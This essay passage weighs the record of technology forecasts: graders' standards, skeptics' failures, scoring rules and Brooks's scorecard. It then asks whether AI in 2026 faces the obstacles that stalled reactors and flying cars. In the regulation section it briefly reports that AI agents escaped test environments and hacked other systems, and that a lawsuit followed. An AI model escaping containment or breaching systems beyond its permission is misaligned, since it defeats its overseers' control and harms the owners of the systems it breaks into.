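Kurzweil is the only futurist in Luu's group whom Karnofsky also discusses. Volunteers assessed his predictions for 2019, and Karnofsky reports that 52 percent of their verdicts were flatly "false". He calls Kurzweil's record between mediocre and fine. Luu objects that totaling the votes is misleading because volunteers chose which predictions to assess. When Luu averaged the votes for each prediction, only 3 of 105 were rated true. But averaging is harsh, like Albright's pass mark, because one or two dissenters can stop a prediction from counting as true.

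Kurzweil rated his own predictions much higher. The Kurzweil Library's *How My Predictions Are Faring* reviews the 147 predictions he made for 2009, and according to Hines he claimed that 78 percent were exactly right and only 3 percent wrong. Luu marked a different list, so Kurzweil's leniency towards himself doesn't entirely explain the gap between 78 and 7 percent.

### Vague wording, easy forecasts and kind judges

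Vague forecasts are easy to mark as correct. Arb gave Asimov full credit for writing that people "may well" use computers to foster creativity. Luu would not have scored that statement at all, because nothing could have proved it false. Albright's judges disagreed most about similarly vague items, such as new techniques for keeping fit. An evaluator who excludes such statements is left with the specific ones, which are harder to get right.

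Safe forecasts also raise a forecaster's score. Someone who gets 36 of 40 safe forecasts and 4 of 40 bold ones right scores 50 percent, the same as someone who gets half of 80 difficult forecasts right. Heinlein earned some of his points by predicting that nobody would invent time travel, and Luu says most of Kurzweil's correct predictions were also safe. Arb tried to correct for this by rating each prediction's difficulty. Asimov got 10 of 21 difficult predictions right, and Heinlein got 1 of 17. But the scorers already knew the outcomes, which can make a correct prediction seem easier than it was.

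Measured accuracy depends as much on the judge's standard as on the forecasts. In each row of this table, the forecasts are the same and only the standard changes.

| Forecasts | Stricter standard | Looser standard |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, marked by Hines | 49% clearly occurred | 74% occurred or came close |
| Mullins's 423 forecasts | 36% near the predicted date | 56% at any date |
| Kott and Perconti's 81 forecasts | 73% more than half right | 89% a promising direction for research |

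Forecasters who grade their own work tend to be generous. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (2009), Hines reviewed 107 forecasts for 2025 that he had helped Joseph Coates, another futurist, produce in the 1990s. He judged 66 percent "on track", including forecasts that factory-built housing would be the norm in rich countries and that people would harvest Antarctic icebergs to water dry regions. He gave the forecasts an average score of 4.1 out of 5, while his colleagues gave them 3.4.

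Washingtonian's *In 1994, the World Future Society Predicted Life in 2025* (2025) reviewed Coates's forecasts and found them most accurate on technology, especially the worldwide broadband network, and wrong about housing, American health care and the spread of democracy. The article was too harsh on at least one point. It rejected a forecast of longer lives because life expectancy in advanced nations had fallen, but in most of them it is several years higher than in 1994. Arb could also be harsh. One reader complained that it had marked Heinlein's 1949 prediction wrong when he wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, although people first flew in space in 1961.

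Forecasters have not become stricter in grading their own predictions. In *You don't get to claim you can see the future* (2026), Carroll graded twenty years of his own predictions in ten industries and wrote that "the pattern never broke".

AI models might judge forecasts more cheaply and consistently. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had language models find and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The models found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of them the same score as Arb did. Where the scores differed, the models' were generally harsher. But Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement is weak evidence that either set is right.

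### Where the counts agree

Forecasters have been better at predicting what will be possible than when. Of the 236 events in Mullins's data that occurred, 84 fell outside the permitted dates. Kott and Perconti's highest figure measures only whether researchers were still making progress in the predicted direction.

Forecasts about computing and communication have also been more accurate than those about physical technologies such as transport. Albright found this in forecasts made in 1967, and Kott and Perconti found it in forecasts made in the 1990s, using different judges. Mullins's results don't test this because they group all non-energy technologies together.

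Faster improvement is a likely reason. Suppose a technology must become four times as good as a forecaster expected before it is useful. If it improves by 37 percent a year, the fastest rate Koh and Magee measured for information technology, it arrives between four and five years late. At 3 percent a year, their slowest rate for energy, it arrives 47 years late.

This advantage applies only when the forecaster knows what has to improve. The AI researchers of the 1960s had the same fast-improving computers, but their forecasts were still off by decades because they also lacked methods that worked. Forecasters can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct trend. Dixon foresaw that telephone lines would become much cheaper, but wrongly expected homes to have many of them.

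### What nobody has counted

None of these studies measures how well people forecast a technology's transformative effects. Albright's judges asked whether an innovation had appeared, and Kott and Perconti deliberately ignored how widely armies had adopted a technology. Mullins checked economic forecasts, which had the lowest success rate of any subject, but these included general predictions, such as growth in world output, that were not about the effects of a particular invention.

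The evidence on social effects is therefore informal. Washingtonian notes that Coates foresaw the internet but not the loneliness and distrust that the magazine blames on it. *Futurism's Track Record*, which is based on wide reading of old predictions, also gives the impression that futurists judged feasibility fairly well, were often too optimistic about dates, and were poor at foreseeing long-term social consequences.

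The counts also leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti considered missing a real technology just as serious as predicting one that never appears, since an army could meet a weapon it had not prepared for. To measure such misses, researchers would have to list the technologies in use in 2020 and search the forecasts of the 1990s for each one. Kott and Perconti recommended research on the problem but did not attempt it.

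## How often were the skeptics right?

Albright, Mullins and the other researchers who scored old forecasts mostly studied predictions that a technology would appear. It is unclear whether anyone has compiled a comparable dataset of predictions that a technology would be late, impossible or unimportant. *Futurism's Track Record* describes a systematic survey of past predictions in general as desirable but probably expensive. Popular anthologies of foolish predictions are no substitute, because their editors leave out the skeptics who were right. The technologies from fusion power to driverless cars therefore provide only a rough estimate of how often skeptics were right.

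### Three kinds of doubt, eleven technologies

This table shows how a skeptic would have done by doubting the best-known forecasts for each technology, whether or not anyone prominent did so.

| Claim | Right | Wrong | Mixed or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not by then" | Fusion power, flying cars, supersonic airliners, molecular assemblers, early AI, video calling, electric cars, driverless cars | mRNA vaccines | Nuclear power |
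| "Never" | Cold fusion | Nuclear power, supersonic airliners, video calling, electric cars, mRNA vaccines, driverless cars | Fusion power, flying cars, molecular assemblers, AI that can do everything people can |
| "It will change little" | Flying cars, supersonic airliners | mRNA vaccines | Nuclear power, video calling, electric cars, driverless cars, AI |

Cold fusion is missing from the first row because its promoters gave no date. The third row omits fusion power, cold fusion and assemblers, which have not arrived. The first row counts nuclear power as mixed because the first reactors came on time, but world capacity in 2000 was far below the forecasts.

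People who doubted the predicted date were right in eight of ten cases, while those who said the technology would never arrive were wrong in six and right in one. The choice of cases exaggerates both results. Most of these technologies are famous for being late, which makes the date skeptics' record look better. Including the Moon landing, which President Kennedy promised in 1961 for the end of the decade and NASA achieved in 1969, would make it look less impressive. Four of the six failed "never" claims concern technologies that are on the list because they eventually arrived.

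Predicting that a technology will never arrive is also harder than predicting that it will miss a given date, because the prediction can be proved wrong at any time. Smalley's claim that molecular assemblers would never appear is still undecided after 25 years.

### Failures of nerve

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke divided skeptics' mistaken denials into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the skeptic has the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the deciding fact is still undiscovered, and the skeptic doesn't allow for the possibility that such a fact exists.

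Clarke's main example of a failure of nerve is Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer. Newcomb supposedly said in 1902 that flight by heavier-than-air machines was impractical and insignificant, "if not utterly impossible". Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* identifies no original source for the quotation, although books such as *Foolish Words* (2003) repeat it.

Newcomb's published views were more careful but still wrong. His September 1901 magazine article, *Is the Airship Coming?*, gave no plain yes or no, but argued that a machine able to carry one man wherever he liked would require "some new metal or some new force". Clarke quotes a firmer version, in which Newcomb considered it practically proved that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. Newcomb later included his essay on flying machines in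 the book *Side-Lights on Astronomy*.

Newcomb's main argument was that flying machines become harder to keep up as they get larger. Doubling every dimension makes a machine eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each part of the wing must support twice the load. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. The geometry is correct, but lift also increases with the square of speed, so the larger machine can stay up by flying about 41 percent faster. Newcomb also thought a flying machine would drop whenever its engine stopped, although people had flown gliders in the 1890s.

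The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, using wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine. Newcomb was therefore wrong even with his qualification about new materials, because known ones were enough. According to Clarke, Newcomb then conceded that flying machines might be possible but denied that one could lift a passenger as well as a pilot. In 1911, two years after Newcomb died, Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York, and Scientific American wondered what Newcomb would have said about a machine that needed no new force or material.

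Other skeptics made similar mistakes, though their arithmetic was correct. A few years after the first flights, the astronomer William Pickering calculated that if 30 horsepower gave 40 miles per hour, 100 miles per hour would take 470 horsepower, because the power needed rises with the cube of the speed. He assumed the aircraft's shape would stay the same, but designers reduced the drag, and within a few years racing aircraft passed 100 miles per hour with less than half the power he had calculated.

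In 1926 a professor named A. W. Bickerton argued, wrongly, that nothing could be shot to the Moon. His reasoning was that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth, and a gram of nitroglycerine holds less than 1,500. But the fuel doesn't have to escape, so a rocket can burn many grams of it near the ground to send one gram of cargo away. In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to take one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the real figure at about one ton.

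"Nerve" is an odd name for these errors, which seem to come more from ignorance than timidity. Newcomb and Campbell were astronomers writing about engineering, and Clarke himself says that Newcomb didn't understand aerodynamics and that Campbell hadn't read the published work on rockets.

### Failures of imagination

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could never know the chemical composition of the stars. Within a few years of his death in 1857, scientists were using the spectroscope to determine it from starlight. Arthur C. Clarke faults Comte only for ruling out that anyone would invent such an instrument, not for failing to imagine it himself.

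Clarke's other main example is Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. Rutherford spoke to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933, and reporters recorded his most famous remark differently. According to *The Times*, as quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), called such expectations "the merest moonshine". The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) went further, reporting that experiments had proved these hopes to be moonshine. Another common version limits the remark to the means and knowledge then available, and none of these versions includes the word "never".

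The *Times* report shows that Rutherford was talking about firing protons at atoms with an accelerator. If, for illustration, each proton carries half a million electronvolts, one in 100 million splits a lithium nucleus, and each split releases 17 million electronvolts, the reactions return about a three-millionth of the energy in the beam. Rutherford was right about this method, which no power station has ever used.

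Rutherford was wrong if he meant that no other method would work, because a chain reaction changes the situation (Europhysics News, 2011). A neutron has no charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it, and a uranium nucleus that splits releases more neutrons that can split others, so no beam has to supply energy for each reaction. In London that autumn, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction while pondering Rutherford's remark. Chemists in Germany found the first evidence of uranium fission in 1938, a reactor ran in Chicago in 1942, and another generated electricity in 1951.

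The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford saw more than he admitted and, according to Backreaction, that he was deliberately hiding his fear of a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that Rutherford feared atomic energy might be released before people had learned to live in peace. In the same Leicester talk, he expected the neutron to become a powerful research tool, which fits Jenkin's account but doesn't establish a motive. If Jenkin is right, the remark is poor evidence of what the leading expert privately believed.

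People who accepted that an invention worked have also failed to imagine its effects. In a lecture given around 1970, Clarke described a British Post Office engineer who said that Americans needed the telephone but Britain had plenty of messenger boys. Early critics of the motor car pointed out that there were no suitable roads outside the cities, which was true until governments built them. Smithsonian magazine's *Don't Let Your Money Fly Away* describes a 1909 warning that commercial flight was a bad investment. That claim is different because it concerns financial returns, and investors can lose money on a technology that changes the world.

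### Skeptics who were right

Clarke concluded from these failures, in his First Law, that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible. Clarke collected examples of the second half without counting the scientists who had correctly called something impossible, so his examples can't show how often such scientists are wrong. The first half is also doubtful, since Clarke himself, then in his early fifties, said in his lecture that ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist by 2001.

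Newcomb's article contains two cases in which the skeptics were right. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off explosives in the sky, and enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd. The expedition failed to make rain. Newcomb also calculated that an airship would need a thousand times the bulk of a train with the same load and would meet a hundred times the resistance. He concluded that airships would not become ordinary carriers of passengers and freight. He was right, although some did carry passengers for a few decades.

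Dreyfus and Lighthill were right that AI would miss its early deadlines, and the physicists who doubted cold fusion were proved right within months. These skeptics each pointed to a particular obstacle, such as the combinatorial explosion in AI or the missing neutrons in cold fusion. Their arguments were weaker when they went beyond that obstacle, as Dreyfus's sometimes did. These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that it is useful to ask a skeptic exactly what would have to change for the technology to work.

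### Why a high hit rate can mislead

Suppose someone predicts every January that a technology won't arrive that year, and it arrives in year 40. That person was right 39 times in 40, or 97.5 percent of the time. But the 39 correct predictions repeat a single opinion, and the only wrong one came in the year that mattered, when the technology arrived.

The Brier score, introduced earlier as the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes, hardly helps. An outcome counts as 1 if the technology arrives that year and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 0 percent chance each year has no error for 39 years and then the largest possible error, so the average is 1 ÷ 40 = 0.0250. Someone who gives 2.5 percent each year scores

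(39 × 0.025² + 0.975²) ÷ 40 ≈ 0.0244

The scores are almost identical, though only the first person ruled the arrival out. (The figures of 0.32 and 0.13 given earlier for two calibrated forecasters come from a version of the score that also counts the chance of the opposite outcome, which doubles every result.)

A logarithmic score separates them. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, averaged across forecasts. Lower is again better. A forecaster who gave 100 percent to the right outcome scores 0 for that year, and the score rises without limit as that probability approaches zero.

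| Chance of arrival given each year | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.0250 | Infinite |
| 0.1 percent | 0.0250 | 0.174 |
| 2.5 percent | 0.0244 | 0.117 |
| 10 percent | 0.0300 | 0.160 |

The Brier score ranks the 10 percent forecaster last, because it adds a small penalty for each of the 39 years in which the event didn't happen. The logarithmic score ranks the person who said 0 percent last, and even ranks 10 percent above 0.1 percent. Its severity is also a drawback, because one careless forecast of 0 percent outweighs a lifetime of good forecasts if the event then happens.

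The two people would also have disagreed about the long run, because a 2.5 percent chance each year adds up to about 64 percent over 40 years (1 − 0.975^40), while a zero chance stays at zero. A skeptic who says "not by then" and one who says "never" can therefore make similar yearly forecasts for decades.

### Brooks's scorecard

In January 2018, Rodney Brooks published predictions with dates attached, a rare public record of a skeptic's forecasts. He didn't include probabilities, so it is impossible to calculate a Brier or logarithmic score for them.

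In July 2026 Brooks settled seven more predictions, some 18 months early, which left 19 open and none due before 2030. He marked six of the seven as right, including his forecasts that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028 and that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of American sales before 2027. Electric cars' share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent. He was too optimistic in the seventh, forecasting that companies would be flying tourists briefly into space more than once a week by 2026.

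In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Rodney Brooks judges that he was "a little too optimistic" overall, although he thinks many readers in 2018 found him very pessimistic. His record is good evidence against the companies whose promises he doubted, but weaker evidence that he could foresee events precisely, because all six of his correct predictions said "no earlier than". Anyone who always predicted no change, a strategy Scott Alexander illustrates with a rock, would have got the same six right.

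Brooks looks most clearly too pessimistic about driverless taxis. He predicted that no major American city would have a service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo already sells such rides. Brooks puts them in a separate category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that resemble what he expected later but differ from what companies had promised. His reason is that remote staff help the cars. That describes the technology fairly, but a passenger could reasonably say he was wrong by at least six years. He did count services like Waymo's when he settled the 50-city prediction, but including them did not change the result.

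On AI, Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as it, though he admits that he had no idea what it would be and was lucky with the date. His marking is generous, because language models are deep learning. As he explains in the January scorecard, they are built from the same sort of networks with many more layers. He foresaw that something important would happen, but he underestimated deep learning. In 2018 he expected the popular press to be announcing the end of the deep learning era by 2020.

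Some surprises don't affect his tally because he made no prediction about them. None of his AI predictions concerned writing software, where he now sees "real progress". He also made no forecast for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. Leaving out a prediction also helped him once, when he nearly forecast the date Bitcoin would fall to $200 but decided he knew too little about it.

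### What a rare miss costs

Predicting that things will stay as they are is accurate in most years. How much the rare misses matter depends on how people use the forecast, which neither score measures.

Suppose, with invented figures, that preparing for a new weapon costs $1 billion a year and being unprepared when it appears would cost $100 billion. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of the weapon appearing that year is above 1 percent. The forecasters who said 0 and 2.5 percent have nearly the same Brier score, but only the second forecast would justify preparing. If being unprepared would cost only $20 billion, the threshold rises to 5 percent, and neither forecast would justify it. The difference between "very unlikely" and "impossible" therefore matters most when being unprepared would cost far more than preparing.

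In December 1945, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb was "impossible for many years" and that the senators could leave it out of their thinking. The Soviet Union first flew a rocket with that range in August 1957. Twelve years is arguably "many", so Bush's timing was defensible.

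Bush's advice to ignore the possibility was much harder to defend, because he could have given the Senate the same date and still recommended a modest research programme in case he was wrong. Clarke writes that the American military virtually abandoned long-range rockets for almost five years, and calls this the greatest failure of nerve in history. But his own account suggests the damage was smaller. Bombs soon became much lighter, so the United States never needed a rocket as large as the Soviet one, which had lost its military purpose by the time it was ready. The Soviet Union used it to launch the first satellite.

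## Does present-day AI face the obstacles that stalled earlier technologies?

By late 2026 deep learning, which Brooks had underestimated, had settled mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. AI is therefore well past proof of principle, a stage that molecular assemblers never reached, but it could still face the obstacles that limited reactors, Concorde and the flying car.

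### How far AI has come

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. Several independent programs checked it within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Understanding it will take much longer, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof also took months of expert guidance, so it is weak evidence of what AI can do alone. OpenAI's October release of 377 mathematical results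 is better evidence, since most came from a single prompt, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem on 2 December. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation maps some line into itself. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded transformation of a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. In a five-page proof, Claude showed that the answer is no by constructing a transformation that doesn't. It borrowed part of the construction from an OpenAI result on a related question, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026). Two respected mathematicians had announced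 the opposite answer in 2013, but withdrew their paper after readers found a gap in it.

Even a strict judge would now mark Simon's 1957 prediction about an important new theorem as fulfilled, 59 years after its deadline.

Ordinary research is a harder test for AI than mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Better models may account for only part of these increases, because researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

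A job is a long series of tasks, so an agent with a 46 percent success rate on each would rarely finish a whole job without help. If a project needs five such tasks in a row and each succeeds independently, the agent would finish it about once in 49 attempts. At March's rate, it would have finished about once in 1,550, so doubling the success rate on single tasks made the whole project 32 times as likely to succeed.

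AI products have been on sale for years, and a quarter of American businesses now use them, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gross and colleagues consider a technology widely used once it reaches 20 percent of its eventual peak. AI has passed that threshold, which would be 20 percent of businesses even if every business eventually adopted it. Reaching it took four years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, or about 70 years from the first neural network machines of the 1950s.

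| Stage | AI in December 2026 | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of principle | Passed | Nuclear fission, after the first reactor ran in 1942 |
| Demonstration | Passed for many tasks, but not for a researcher's whole job | The car that steered itself for 98 percent of a journey across America in 1995 |
| Saleable product | Passed, with sales growing fast | Nuclear reactors around 1970 |
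| Wide use | Recently reached, mostly light use | Video calling after 2020 |
| Transformation | Not yet | None |

### Physical limits

The power needed to hover limits flying cars, but no known law of physics similarly prevents AI from improving. An unsolved problem could still stall AI if some ability stayed out of reach however much computing power companies added. Research judgement may be such an ability. OpenAI's staff still complain about their agents' judgement, and when they discussed ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, they credited those ideas to people. However, they said an agent had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

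Anyone who expects AI to succeed at management or medicine because it can prove theorems could be repeating the mistake of the 1960s researchers, whose programs also did best on problems with clear rules. But those programs failed as soon as the problems grew larger, whereas current systems have solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

AI also needs ever more chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

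Electricity supply is growing much more slowly. In November 2026 the IEA projected that the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, with AI responsible for three quarters of the increase. It expects grid connection delays and shortages of memory and power equipment to limit growth.

By a rough estimate, electricity supply would slow the growth of AI computing to about twofold a year, unless power companies build faster than the IEA expects. The estimate assumes that AI used a fifth of data centres' electricity in 2025, in which case the IEA's projection implies that AI will use about five times as much in 2030. If the energy needed for each calculation also falls by 30 percent a year, that would support about 30 times as much computing, compared with nearly 100 times as much if computing grew 2.5-fold a year. AI's position resembles that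 of the electric car, which depended on better batteries, except that AI is already useful with the electricity it has.

### The cost of AI

Unlike the makers of Concorde, Anthropic has customers who pay nearly enough to cover its running costs. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, or 3 percent of revenue, according to Fortune's report on its November filing, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company mainly blamed the loss on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes.

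Anthropic's spending commitments are a greater risk than its losses. They total about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company can afford this only if revenue keeps growing quickly, and quarterly growth had already slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent. American utilities took a similar risk with reactors around 1970, and cancelled many of them when electricity sales slowed. If AI revenue also falls short, companies could lack the money to train better models, though existing ones would remain.

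Heavy use of AI is also expensive for customers. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at the prices the company charges outsiders, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. Over 240 working days, the median comes to $576,000, which few employers would pay to support an ordinary office worker. But most office work needs much less computing than AI research, and AI companies have strong reasons to lower the cost.

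### Regulation

Joby can't start routine passenger flights until the FAA approves its aircraft, but an AI company can usually release a product first and deal with regulators later. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a full year, it could be fined up to about $2 billion. Its spending commitments are far larger than that, so losing the European market would be a more serious threat.

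Hall blames lawsuits for the decline of private flying. Lawsuits could make AI more expensive too, but so far AI sales have kept growing. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 escapes, EconoTimes reports. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg.

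American export rules affect who can build advanced AI more than whether anyone can. Since 19 November, exporters have needed licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a Chinese AI laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres. Europe's rules on genetically modified maize similarly affected where the crop spread.

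Existing law is likely to slow AI more in fields where someone needs a licence or is legally responsible for mistakes, such as medicine and driving. California's decision to bar driverless taxis from freeways is an early example.

### Strong demand, small measured effects

Unlike the makers of the first flying cars, AI companies have no difficulty finding buyers, and their own researchers value the technology highly. When asked a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents.

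Most people use AI much less. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. Video calling followed a similar pattern.

The effect on profits has also been limited. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that 37 percent of companies saw any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. This measure could miss progress, because it counts a company the same whether its gains are tiny or large. But it shows that AI has not recently brought measurable gains to many new companies.

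The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised American output by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effects of the stock market boom. These gains come from investment in AI and from the wealth the boom has created for shareholders, not from using AI to do more work. Furman calls the evidence that AI has made workers more productive "debatable and not large". Governments and companies also spent heavily on reactors and supersonic aircraft before they knew how useful these would be.

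### Can AI speed its own spread?

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI's economic effects will take decades, using electricity as a main precedent. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners had redesigned their buildings and changed how people worked. The essay also distinguishes how many people use AI from how much they use it. In a 2024 survey it cites, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but the technology accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. The Gallup and McKinsey figures suggest that the essay's argument still fit most workplaces in 2026.

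The best reply is that AI, unlike an electric motor, can do some of the work of adapting a company to use it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a sufficiently capable system would work like a new remote colleague, so a company could give it an account and a list of tasks without reorganising around it. He expected such systems to arrive before companies had finished adapting to weaker ones, so the economic effects might come suddenly after years of disappointment.

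AI laboratories show how quickly AI can spread under good conditions. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. But an AI laboratory is about the easiest place for AI to spread, because its staff understand the models, already do most of their work on computers, and rarely need outside permission to change how they work. Even there, people can remain a bottleneck. In one case Anthropic described, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data-processing system, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. A hospital would need more such approvals and have more reason to take its time over them.

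AI helps to develop its own successors more directly than any of the earlier technologies did. Nuclear reactors couldn't design better reactors, for example, and Concorde didn't make the next airliner cheaper to develop. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

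The size of the effect is uncertain. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also explains that outsiders can't examine much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even the lower figure would set AI apart from American reactors, which took longer to build over time.

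Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about what happens after a capability exists, so faster research doesn't refute it. OpenAI's agents also succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models, which is part of bringing AI to users. A clear rise in the number of companies profiting from AI, or in the productivity gains that Furman finds unimpressive, would be better evidence against their argument than AI proving another famous theorem.

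## How far should the record lower belief in imminent transformative AI?

Slow adoption is one reason to doubt that AI will transform the economy soon. Another is the record of earlier technologies, some of which also had working machines and eager buyers. A skeptic can turn that record into an argument with three premises:

1. Heralded technological revolutions usually miss their dates.
2. Transformative AI is a heralded revolution.
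3. Nothing known about it outweighs the base rate.

If all three are true, transformative AI probably won't arrive soon. "Soon" here means by the end of 2036, ten years away, because nobody can test the claim without a date. The argument doesn't show that transformative AI will never arrive.

### Do heralded revolutions usually miss their dates?

Famous failures make the record look worse than it is. Eight out of ten of the best-known technologies missed their forecast dates, but 37 percent of the technology forecasts in Mullins's broader collection came true near the predicted date. Most still failed, so the premise that technologies usually fail to arrive when predicted holds if "usually" means about two times in three.

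A more serious objection is that forecasts about modern AI have missed in both directions. The best-known forecast with too early a date came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do their work better within five years, or ten at most. The ten years ran out in 2026. American radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune. *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, in Radiology Business, reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 55 percent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016.

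The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Pay and staff numbers show the advice was bad, but they don't directly test whether AI reads scans better than doctors. Radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors, so hospitals could need more of them even if AI were better at reading scans. Hinton has since said that he thought too narrowly about image analysis, and that he was wrong about the speed but right about the direction, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

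Forecasts of AI's abilities have gone wrong within a single year. Many forecasters use METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. Greenblatt (2025) explains in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon was doubling every 135 days that year, faster than the historical 210, but without any very large jump.

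Five months later Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, made the opposite mistake. The best model's horizon was then about five hours, and she expected it to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already judged her forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour measurement was rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

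### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts on the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. The table shows the average chance each group gave to AI results that later happened.

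| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
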